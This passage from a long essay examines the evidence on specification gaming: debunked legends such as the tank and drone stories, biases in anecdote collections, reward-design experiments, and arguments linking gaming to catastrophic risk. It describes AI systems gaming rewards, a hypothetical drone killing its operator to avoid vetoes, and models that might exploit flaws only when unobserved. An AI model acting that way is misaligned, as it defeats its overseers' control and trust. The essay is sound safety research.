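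The timing label comes from a set of machine-generated classifications that also puts the boat under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the agent was pursuing the score that people had given it. Another set of labels in the entry more accurately classifies the problem as one of specification, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designer's intent. The phrase about deployment and harm looks like a template that the database fills in with names. Readers of the whole entry will probably not be misled, but anyone who uses the timing field to count failures of deployed systems will include the boat agent, which no customer ever used.

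### The neural network and the weather

Unlike the retellings so far, the most famous cautionary tale about a program that learned the wrong thing probably did not begin with a real experiment. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The researchers train it on half of their pictures, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new pictures, it does no better than chance. Eventually somebody notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

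Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, told the story this way in 2008 to illustrate a basic problem in machine learning. He said he had seen several versions but never found an original source. Branwen searched for one for more than five years without success, then collected the published versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

The oldest printed version of the tank story in Branwen's collection is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI. In their version, the tanks are in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. In a textbook by Blay Whitby, the army uses the range in the morning and the photographer returns after lunch, so the network relies on the angle of the shadows. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the network was inside unmanned tanks in the 1991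 Gulf War, where it did nothing on sunny days and fired wildly on hazy ones. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

Warnings that the story may be untrue tend to disappear when it is retold. The Dreyfuses' article calls it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in almost the same words in a book of the same year without calling it a legend.

Branwen traces the tank story to two events in the early 1960s. At Philco-Ford, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognized tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which kept the team from publishing them. The other event was a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. Computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that the story came from him. He said he had attended the talk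 about fifty years earlier and stood up afterwards to suggest that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

According to Branwen, people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they treated it as a finding, and later tellers invented the failed test that the story needed. Kanal's team could not easily have corrected them because its results were secret. Fredkin's suggestion may also have been wrong, if this was the system he heard about, because an earlier report from the project describes processing the photographs to remove their overall brightness.

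This reconstruction is uncertain because Fredkin was remembering a meeting from half a century before, and Branwen infers that the talk was about Kanal's system. Nobody can rule out that an army network once learned to detect the weather. Still, none of the many versions names a team or cites a report of the failure, and they contradict each other on almost every detail beyond the basic story. A real project would probably have left some trace by now.

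The warning in the story is sound. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Branwen's readers about his project to recognize 54 kinds of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single kind. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The trained classifier was surprisingly accurate, but when the team checked which parts of the pictures it used, they found that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

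Alongside the mushrooms, the Hackaday article mentions a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a growth malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This case is harder to judge because, as Branwen points out, dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler carries real information and relying on it need not make the classifier less accurate in a clinic.

Branwen argues that people should stop telling the untrue story, since true cases exist and the untrue one doesn't show how common or serious the problem is. Branwen also thinks the story draws attention to the lesser danger. More varied photographs can correct a network that has learned to recognize the weather, but more data can't correct a reward function that rewards the wrong thing, and a better algorithm makes that problem worse. So the page ends with "alternative examples", most of them about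 faulty objectives, and these became one of the sources of Krakovna's list. Ten of the 62 entries in the later copy credit Branwen, including the one about the bicycle that rode in circles.

Some of the replacements are also poorly documented. One is a plan for a Mars mission that made its supplies last longest by killing two-thirds of the crew. The only source given is an online username, and the copy of the master list leaves the story out. Another replacement, about Eurisko, shows how much a summary can change a story. Eurisko was a program from around 1980 that improved its own rules of thumb, or heuristics. The master list describes a "game-playing agent" that gained points by falsely entering its name as the author of valuable items. According to Branwen, who cites a 1983 paper by the program's creator, Douglas Lenat, individual heuristics inside Eurisko edited important results to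 claim credit for them, and Lenat responded by making the program's core unmodifiable. If Branwen's account is right, Eurisko was an early case of something close to reward tampering, rather than the trick in a game that the list describes.

Retelling can also make a deliberate demonstration sound like an accident. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They made it bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault when shown explanations of its decisions. Branwen quotes an article from the following year in which a network had learned to rely on the snow by mistake.

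### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator decided whether it could strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send refusals.

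The account spread widely online. On 2 June the society said in an added notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*. An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation took place. The defence news site The War Zone, which had reported the test as real, changed its headline to *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. It put the correction in an update below the opening paragraph, which still describes a simulated test.

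The story was easy to believe because its logic is that of the real cases. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator protects three of them. A drone that obeys scores 7, and one that gets rid of the operator can score 10. A penalty of more than 3 points for killing the operator makes that plan worse than obeying. It does nothing about the tower, and destroying the tower still allows a score of 10. (The numbers are invented.) In general, if the operator vetoes a share v of N sites and the penalty is P, killing the operator pays whenever

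P < vN.

The arithmetic shows only that the reward would have favoured the attack. The drone could have learned to attack in training only if the simulation let it destroy the operator and the tower, and let it fire after losing contact. Somebody would have had to program all of this, and could just as well have made the drone hold its fire whenever it lost contact. The War Zone raised a similar question before the correction, asking why the designers had relied on deducting points when they could have blocked attacks on friendly forces altogether.

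Hamilton said in his correction that the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need to, because the result was plainly plausible. That is reasonable as a point about incentives, but people repeated the story because they thought a machine had actually done it. Sims saw his creatures fall over, so he did not have to argue that this was a plausible outcome of his fitness function. Hamilton's drone story did not come from a training run, so it provides no evidence about what an optimizer will find.

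## How representative the collected cases are

Even with the invented and garbled stories removed, a collection of exploits cannot show how common specification gaming is. Yet Dharna and colleagues conclude from the 26 anecdotes they collected that a tendency towards unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, and Lehman and colleagues write that their anecdotes highlight how common surprising results are in practice. Both claims may well be true, but they need a different kind of evidence.

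A list of cases alone can't show how often optimization ends in gaming, how serious the typical case is, or which settings are most prone to it, because each answer is a proportion and the list supplies only the numerator.

### The missing denominator

Suppose that researchers run 10,000 experiments and publish 90 reports about them. All 90 are true, each concerns a different experiment, and all describe gaming. (The numbers are invented.) If g is the share of experiments in which gaming occurred and r is the share of those cases that anyone reported, then

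10,000 × g × r = 90, so g = 0.009 / r.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 experiments with 90 reports of gaming, gaming occurred in 300 experiments (3 percent) if people reported 30 percent of cases, and in 9,000 (90 percent) if they reported only 1 percent. The reports are therefore consistent with gaming being rare or nearly universal, and they establish only a minimum rate of 0.9 percent. For the real collections, even a minimum rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many experiments were run.

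The other two questions have the same difficulty. In the version with 300 cases, suppose half of the 10,000 experiments involved games and half involved machines, with 150 cases of specification gaming in each half. If researchers report 75 of the game cases and 15 of the machine cases, specification gaming will look five times as common in games as in machines, although the actual rates are equal. Or suppose 60 of the 300 cases cost somebody money, and only 3 of those become public, along with 87 harmless ones. Costly cases then make up 20 percent of all cases but about 3 percent of the reports.

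The rate of specification gaming also depends on the unit counted. A team might write four reward functions for a robot, see it exploit only the first, and finish with one that works. The gaming rate would be 100 percent by project, 25 percent by reward function and zero by finished product. Someone planning a research budget would need the rate by project, while a customer would care about the rate by finished product.

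### Which cases reach a collection

People retell exploits that are visible, funny and easy to explain in a sentence. In the later copy of the master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, 28 of the 62 rows link to a picture or video. The compilers also have their own preferences. Krakovna wanted the list to be comprehensive, according to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, but her rule of including only clear hacks excludes milder cases. Dharna and colleagues asked especially for behaviour that "could be seen as unsafe". These filters make the typical case look more bizarre, and perhaps more worrying, than it is.

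Other cases are never written up. Lehman and colleagues describe a convention of reporting the final, successful experiments as if nobody had run any others, and say that reviewers often punish authors who depart from it. An exploit that researchers notice and quickly fix is therefore left out of the paper.

Some of the collected cases would not make a good video. In a new first-hand account, Mikayel Samvelyan, who also supplied the StarCraft story, told Dharna and colleagues about Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that caused the second model to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them.

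Undetected cases are the hardest to allow for. Published papers had reported the program repairs that Qi's team re-examined as successes, and without that check, the papers would still be taken as evidence that the method worked. Nobody knows how many similar results remain unchallenged.

No one can calculate the net effect of these biases. Published cases are almost certainly far fewer than those that occurred, because reporting one takes effort and brings little reward. But someone who reads about 62 exploits in a row, with no uneventful experiments in between, may overestimate the *share* of experiments that produce exploits.

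Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises people most often because researchers selected for something other than what they intended. Their experience gives this opinion some weight, but they are comparing causes of surprise, not estimating how often experiments surprise anyone.

### What the master list contains

This section roughly codes the list's 62 rows by method and setting to show what kind of sample they form. A row's method is evolutionary if the row describes evolved solutions or a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning if it describes an agent trained on a reward, and "other" otherwise. Its setting is a game if the program played a game or sport or controlled characters in one. "Other simulation" covers simulated bodies, machines, organisms and atoms.

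| Setting | Evolutionary | Reinforcement learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 6 | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| Other simulation | 13 | 9 | 0 | 22 |
| Physical device | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot arm, unclear whether real | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Software, data, text or no stated setting | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 7 | 62 |

Several rows could fit in another category. Hide-and-seek, for instance, counts here as a game but is equally a physics simulation. The main pattern, that about four-fifths of the cases happened in games or other simulations, would hold under any reasonable classification.

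None of the 62 rows meets the rule for harm, which requires a reported injury, financial loss or lasting damage to property. The closest cases include a language model that produced obscene text after a programming error reversed its reward, and the overpowered ships in Elite Dangerous, a case that probably involved no optimizer.

Researchers try out new optimizers where failures do little harm, so the harmless failures they see do not show that gaming is usually harmless. The harm depends on the setting, as in a fusion research case that Dharna and colleagues take from an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers. His team trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor in Switzerland. The controller kept the plasma stable partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This strategy would have been clever and harmless in a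 simulator that did not model wear, but it put a lot of mechanical strain on the real machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again. After the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, it managed without them.

The table does not show which method is more prone to gaming. The 25 evolutionary cases owe much to Lehman's call, which went to people who work on digital evolution. Games account for the most cases, but they are also a standard place to test reinforcement learning, and their scores make exploits easy to spot.

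Of the list's 62 rows, 32 cite a source from 2017 to 2019, the years around its launch, 29 cite one from any other year, and one has no date. Specification gaming may have become more common in those years because reinforcement learning was growing quickly, but people had also just started to collect examples. Two of the 32 rows are older stories that had no published source until Lehman and colleagues printed them.

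The 62 rows are also not independent. Seven projects supply 17 of them, including three each from Sims's creatures and PlayFun, a program that played old Nintendo games and paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These projects may have been unusually prone to exploits, or their creators may have been more willing than most to report them.

### Studies that began with a defined sample

In 2020, Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying how often researchers in digital evolution are surprised. They noted that the survey would rely on self-reports, and that checking these against physiological signals would be expensive. Their 2026 sequel again collected stories. An appendix to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) contains something closer to the proposed survey, though about reinforcement learning.

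One survey questioned 24 practitioners from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, who had all designed a reward function in the previous year. Seven of them, or 29 percent, had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward function to close it. Ordinary failure was more common. Thirteen had changed the reward function because the agent's performance levelled off too low, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Respondents could choose several answers. Only four had seen no suboptimal behaviour.

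The sample of 24 is very small and wasn't drawn at random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 15 and 50 percent, and the answers cover only loopholes that somebody noticed. Still, the figure gives some idea of how many cases the collections miss. If 29 percent held for just 1,000 projects, practitioners would have closed about 290 loopholes, while the copy of the master list has 30 reinforcement learning cases in total.

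The main part of the study was an experiment with 30 people from four American universities, mostly doctoral students, who had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an advanced course in it. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent lives for 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, matches the task exactly. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 percent of the participants used a shaped one.

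Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared that policy's true performance with the best possible. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 16 of the 30 people, or 53 percent, had written a reward function that failed to describe a task they fully understood.

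One participant's reward function gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. The agent can earn about 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking forever. Walking to the food also earns 0.5 per step until the agent gets thirsty. Each step of eating then earns an extra 0.5, but each step back to the water, hungry and thirsty, earns 0.55 less than staying there would have.

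Whether the trip to the food is worthwhile depends on the distance. In a rough calculation without discounting, an agent 3 steps from the food averages 7.3 steps of eating, which gain it 3.6, and 2.7 steps of walking back thirsty, which lose it 1.5. At 9 steps, the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives and has to turn round. It averages only 3.9 steps of eating and 6.1 of walking back, gaining 1.9 and losing 3.4, so it does better by never eating. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

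Booth and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to people rating how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up over time. They found that 83 percent of participants rated situations by how good they were, and only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. Rewarding the bicycle for each step towards the goal is the same mistake.

The 53 percent figure is the rate of faulty proxies in one artificial task, where designers had an hour to work and the optimizer was perfect. A real learner might never find the faulty policy, and a real designer would have weeks to notice it. On the other hand, real tasks are rarely simple enough to describe with four numbers.

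Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can work with one learner and fail with another. They tested 5,196 reward functions with the same algorithm at two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the functions by true performance at each. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. A failure rate may therefore apply only to a particular combination of reward function, learner and environment.

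Knox and colleagues examined finished work by specialists, and also chose their sample before looking for flaws. Of their 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and 6 came from respected venues closer to the car industry. Most of these papers had passed demanding reviews, so the flaws in nearly all of them are hard to attribute to a poor sample. Booth and colleagues report that all 19 used rewards designed by trial and error. In the survey, 22 of the 24 practitioners had also designed their rewards this way.

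But the sanity checks themselves involve judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive method in the literature for validating a reward function, though it describes the checks as hard to apply. One check is whether the reward unintentionally encourages unwanted behaviour, which nobody can work out by hand for city traffic. A reviewer can miss flaws, or object to some that no trained car would exploit.

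A flawed reward has to pass through several stages before it becomes an anecdote. A search has to find the flaw, a person has to notice, and that person has to tell someone. Knox and colleagues looked for flaws in the rewards themselves, before any of these stages, and the survey of 24 practitioners asked about flaws that an agent had exploited and a person had noticed. The recount of GenProg's repairs is unusual in that it also caught what people had missed, but it covers only a few old systems and a set of weak tests, and there is no reason to expect a similar failure rate for robots. (Researchers have since measured gaming rates in language models directly.)

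### The comparison with ape-language research

The best-known criticism of anecdotal evidence in AI safety, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), is about research on "scheming" rather than specification gaming. Scheming is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

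The most famous anecdote from that period is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as an invented compound, but they had not counted her other combinations, so nobody could say how often an apt one would come up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the exchanges between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking over and over for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues note that this closely resembles reward hacking, since signing more or less at random eventually produced the food.

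Summerfield and colleagues' main example from AI is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and claimed to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher contributed. Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that credits models with beliefs and intentions.

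They do not extend this to specification gaming, and they cite a large literature on it as one reason to think that scheming is possible. Scheming is harder to establish because one has to show that a system is hiding a goal, and the same words or actions might come from following instructions or from a simple mistake. The score and the film of the CoastRunners boat are enough to show that it gamed its score, because that claim does not depend on intent, and chance is not a serious explanation for a boat that keeps circling in time with the targets.

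Parts of the criticism do apply to these cases. Explanations of why an exploit worked need controls as much as claims about scheming do, and some of the classic cases lack them. Nobody reported switching off the computers near the evolved radio, and the PAIRED team never established whether its agents had colluded. The complaint about language applies to phrases such as "playing dead", which imply a motive the experiment did not test. The complaint about counting applies in full whenever someone cites the stories as evidence that gaming is common.

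One reply is that an anecdote used only as an existence proof doesn't need data on how often such cases occur. If a company says that its system always does what its designers intended, a single good counterexample refutes the claim, however many tries it took to find. Summerfield and colleagues partly accept this, saying that anecdotes are useful for illustrating what a model can do. But they worry that later readers forget that an anecdote shows only what can happen. The compilers of the gaming stories share some of the blame for this, because they have themselves used words like "commonplace".

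Another reply is that counts can also mislead. The 53 percent in Booth's experiment is exact, but it would be a poor guide to a warehouse robot. An engineer may learn more about what to look for from a well-described anecdote. That is a good reason to keep telling these stories, but they do not help anyone decide how much testing to pay for.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers state with each example how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. OpenAI could have done this for its boat-racing example in one more sentence, giving the number of training runs and how many ended with the boat in the lagoon. Bird and Layzell came close in 2002, reporting how many of their runs produced true oscillators but not how many of the others produced radios.

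## The argument from these cases to stronger optimizers

In its post on the circling boat, OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game". Clark and Amodei wrote about it because they saw a general difficulty behind it. People can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, which often works well but sometimes leads to dangerous actions. Other writers on AI safety have extended this reasoning to systems far more capable than a boat-racing agent. Pieced together from several of them, the argument makes six claims:

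1. Optimizers sometimes game their objectives.
2. This happens with many different methods of optimization.
3. Designers often fail to foresee the exploit.
4. Repairing exploits one at a time will not keep up.
5. Stronger optimizers make the problem worse.
6. A sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe this way.

The collected cases support the claims at the top of this list much better than those at the bottom.

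### What the cases contribute

One sound case is enough to show that gaming happens, and the collections contain dozens. They are also good evidence that gaming doesn't depend on the optimization method. It has appeared both when random changes were made to the switches on a circuit board and when neural networks were trained, and these methods have little in common except that a person chose the score. Lehman and colleagues point to the same problem in biology. Researchers who breed proteins in the laboratory often select with a quick test because the property they want is slow to measure, and they can end up with molecules that pass the test but fall short on that property.

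Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds a case from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid for rat tails to get rid of rats, and people began farming rats. Lehman concludes that incentives are hard to design in any field and that people are habitually overconfident about their ability to design them. Because the rat farmers knew what the authorities wanted, they are a poor comparison for an evolved circuit but perhaps a good one for a more capable system.

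The claim about foresight is harder to support with these cases, because people collected them for being surprising. They do show that expertise is not enough protection. According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do with a fitness function, but even they sometimes get comical results when they start using a new simulation. This foresight seems to come from practice in a particular setting and to carry over only partly to others. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for exploits as an adversary would, and to watch what the solutions do as well as read their scores.

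Krakovna and colleagues, the usual source for the claim about stronger optimizers, argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. This can happen when an exploit scores higher than the intended solution but is much harder to find. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 solves the task as intended, and one in a million is an exploit with a higher score. A search that tries 10,000 random candidates will almost certainly find the intended solution and has about a 1 percent chance of finding the exploit. A search that tries 10 million will almost certainly find both and keep the exploit because it scores higher.

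If an exploit is easier to find than the intended solution but scores lower, a stronger search can move past the exploit and find what the designer wanted. This would not have helped with the circling boat, because circling the lagoon scored more than finishing the race. It probably would have helped with Taylor and Massey's swimmers, which gave one push and drifted, because steady swimming would have scored higher. Stronger optimization therefore does harm mainly where the best exploit outscores the best intended solution. Most anecdotes describe one optimizer working on one objective, so they cannot show which situation is more common.

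El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a similar condition differently. In their model, a higher score among the top candidates tends to mean a worse result if the gap between measure and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They suspect this could affect almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment where it is used, and that ordinary tests before release would miss it. None of the anecdotes includes enough data to show how this gap is distributed in a real task.

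The inference to catastrophe goes furthest beyond the cases. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from collected examples, including the claw in front of the camera, and argues that rewards become harder to specify as systems produce more complex outputs. It gives two hypothetical examples: a system rewarded for stock market profits might manipulate prices, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might falsify data. In both, as in the boat case, the system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. But the boat case is not evidence about whether anyone would give such a system enough freedom to do this, or would notice in time.

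### Whether repair keeps up

The best evidence against the argument is the record of repairs. Lehman writes that researchers in evolutionary computation usually solve reward hacking by iteration, which in a simulation may take little more than time and effort. A typical example is NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

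Krakovna answers that a single loophole looks obvious afterwards but fifty do not. This works well against the objection that the designers should have known, but less well against the objection that they found the loopholes and fixed them, because somebody found every loophole on the list.

A better answer is that the designers could tolerate failed versions because these did little harm and were quick to replace. Some repairs failed or led to another exploit. Krcah's second measure of jumping rewarded somersaulting poles, Ofria's first repair only slowed his organisms' progress, and Punch's physicists gave up after their corrected model produced a second impossible result. Suppose that each version of a fitness function has a one-in-three chance of being free of serious exploits. On average the designer needs three versions, which in a simulation may take a few weeks. If the first version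 has to work, because it controls a machine among people, the same designer has a two-in-three chance of failing. Lehman makes this contrast too, noting that a fitness function for a robot that evolves in an office must do no harm even in its early versions.

Someone also has to notice a loophole before it can be repaired, and Ngo and colleagues make an argument about this that does not depend on the number of loopholes. When trainers penalize the misbehaviour they catch, the misbehaviour they miss remains. If a system then stops misbehaving visibly, its supervisors can't tell whether it has improved or moved on to exploits they can't see. Something like this happened with Ofria's screen, even though the organisms had no intelligence.

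Repair usually worked in these cases, but the conditions were favourable. Failures did little harm, and exploits were easy to see once somebody looked. The cases therefore don't show that repair fails to scale. Whether repair will keep working as optimizers get stronger depends on how many of those conditions last.

### Harm that stayed in the laboratory

The lack of serious harm offers little reassurance because the experiments took place in simple, controlled settings. Lehman describes a typical simulation in evolutionary robotics as a wheeled robot in an enclosed space that contains only walls and a few objects needed for the task, such as a light switch. Nothing in it can be damaged. When researchers transfer the result to a real robot, they often build the real room to resemble the simulated one and supervise a single trial closely.

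Exploits of simulator bugs may be relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator, because designers can make false assumptions there too. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem was a false assumption about the environment, in this case that the simulator had no exploitable bugs. A designer of a system that directs city traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Such assumptions are rarely written down, because they concern things that never occurred to the designer.

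A system operating outside a simulator also has more opportunities for reward tampering, because it might be able to influence the computer that stores its reward or the people who judge it.

This reply removes the reassurance, but it is not evidence of danger. Real settings have protections that a simulation lacks. For example, operators can refuse to use a system that behaves strangely, and they would have rejected the circling boat.

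### Understanding what was meant

Many of the exploits look stupid. A creature that falls over doesn't know that its designer wanted it to walk, and it is natural to think that a more intelligent system would understand what its designer wanted. The small boat race provides some evidence for this, since one language model drove proper laps without being told to.

The usual reply is that a system can understand what its designer intended and still be optimized for something else. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies someone else's homework. The student knows that the teacher wants the class to learn the material, but the mark depends on the answers. Similarly, two versions of a system might understand a task equally well, but one does what the designer meant and scores 90, while the other uses a loophole and scores 100. Training that reinforces high scores will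 favour the second.

Understanding may even help a system find the loophole. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model trained on human approval benefits from being able to predict what its supervisors are looking for. The same ability lets it predict which mistakes they will overlook and which opinions they would like to hear repeated.

The reply is strongest when training on a flawed score shapes the behaviour. But a system that already follows instructions sensibly, and isn't trained further on the score, has no pressure towards the loophole. In that case, better understanding should remove many of the exploits that came from ignorance. It also lets designers state a goal in words instead of reducing it to the height of a block.

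OpenAI proposed learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, to build the understanding into the objective itself. The learned reward would still be a proxy, though a better one. Clark and Amodei also pointed out that if a neural network works out the reward, it may give some odd inputs a high value for no sensible reason, and an optimizer could find them.

### Systems with no picture of their overseers

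Ngo and colleagues are particularly concerned with what they call situationally-aware reward hacking. They use "situational awareness" to mean a system's ability to choose actions using knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is a machine-learning system and how people are likely to react. A system with this ability could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only when it predicted that nobody would detect it.

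Ofria's organisms have been described as a precursor. The outward pattern matches, but the organisms made no predictions, and once Ofria randomized the inputs they could get through the test only by chance. A system that could reason about being tested might have looked for another sign of a test, such as the pause before each one.

The objection is correct about deliberate deception, since none of the early systems had any representation of a designer or a judge. The cases can't show that an optimizer will learn to model its overseers, let alone use that model against them. Ngo and colleagues rely on other evidence for that part of their argument. For example, they tested a version of GPT-4 on difficult questions about matters such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85 percent correctly. This is evidence about an ability that the evolved creatures plainly lacked, though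 knowing such facts is not the same as acting on them to deceive anyone.

The objection doesn't refute the rest of the argument. A system can do damage by optimizing the wrong thing without trying to deceive anyone, just as the claw misled its human judges without having any concept of a person.

### Which kinds of Goodhart failure the cases illustrate

The four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish are very unevenly represented. Regressional failure, in which selection for a high score also selects for noise, is hardly there at all, although they consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. If the goal U and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, a candidate's expected true value is

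expected U = V × (variance of U) / (variance of U + variance of the noise).

When the true value and the error in the score have equal variance, a candidate that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average. It is still the best choice available, and anyone who knows the variances can correct the estimate, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat. People don't submit such cases to anecdote collections, because a robot that is half as good as its score is only disappointing.

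Most of the famous cases are extremal, and they include both of the subtypes that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. In one subtype, the measure is a simplification that works over the ordinary range. Punch's energy model was probably reliable for carbon atoms at normal distances but absurd for atoms in the same place. In the other subtype, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes abruptly at some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. Feldt's landing software behaved very similarly when it produced forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero.

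*Embedded Agency* argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than the steady drift of regressional failure, because it involves a sharp change as a system scales up. If a designer sees the score and the goal rise together, the system may not yet have reached the point where that change occurs.

Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who raises students' marks by altering the records. Only a few of the cases are this direct, the clearest being the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers. The claw might also count, since it changed what the judges saw without moving the object, but it could equally be an extremal case in which a camera angle stopped being informative.

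In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The best example among the stories is the NetHack Challenge, where the adversaries were human contestants who had read the ranking rules. Evolved creatures and simple game-playing agents had no goals of their own that could conflict with the designer's. Some later experiments with language models also provide little evidence of adversarial failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model optimizes a learned reward too hard, but describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments because the models were not capable enough. It warns that its results may not hold for more capable models. The classic cases therefore offer the least evidence for the kind of failure that worries people most about advanced systems.

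### A theorem about imperfect rewards

If the anecdotes are too particular to support a general conclusion, a mathematical result might seem to support it instead. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order, as a reward and its double do.

Their cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. The owner values each of the three rooms at 1, but the proxy pays only for the attic and the bedroom. With fixed plans this proxy is unhackable. Now let the robot leave some things to chance:

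| Policy | Proxy value V | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, every day | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every day and the attic on a random nine days in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours cleaning only the attic, while the owner would much rather have the kitchen cleaned too. With fixed plans, the robot can't give up less than a whole room's worth of V. If it can randomize between plans, it can give up a tenth of a room's worth of V and gain a whole room that the proxy ignores.

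The general proof also relies on mixing policies at random. Suppose that V and U never disagree about a pair of policies and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. Let the robot follow the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, V and U both rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. Any other policy therefore ties on V with the mixture at some p = a, and on U with the mixture at some p = b. If a and b were different, the mixture halfway between them would beat that policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, so V and U would disagree. Therefore a must equal b for every policy, which means that V and U rank all policies alike.

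This version assumes that the robot can pick a policy at the start and keep to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the result separately for policies that choose afresh at each step, and show that it still holds among only the policies that come close to the highest possible proxy score. Some useful unhackable proxies exist if the robot is limited to a finite list of policies.

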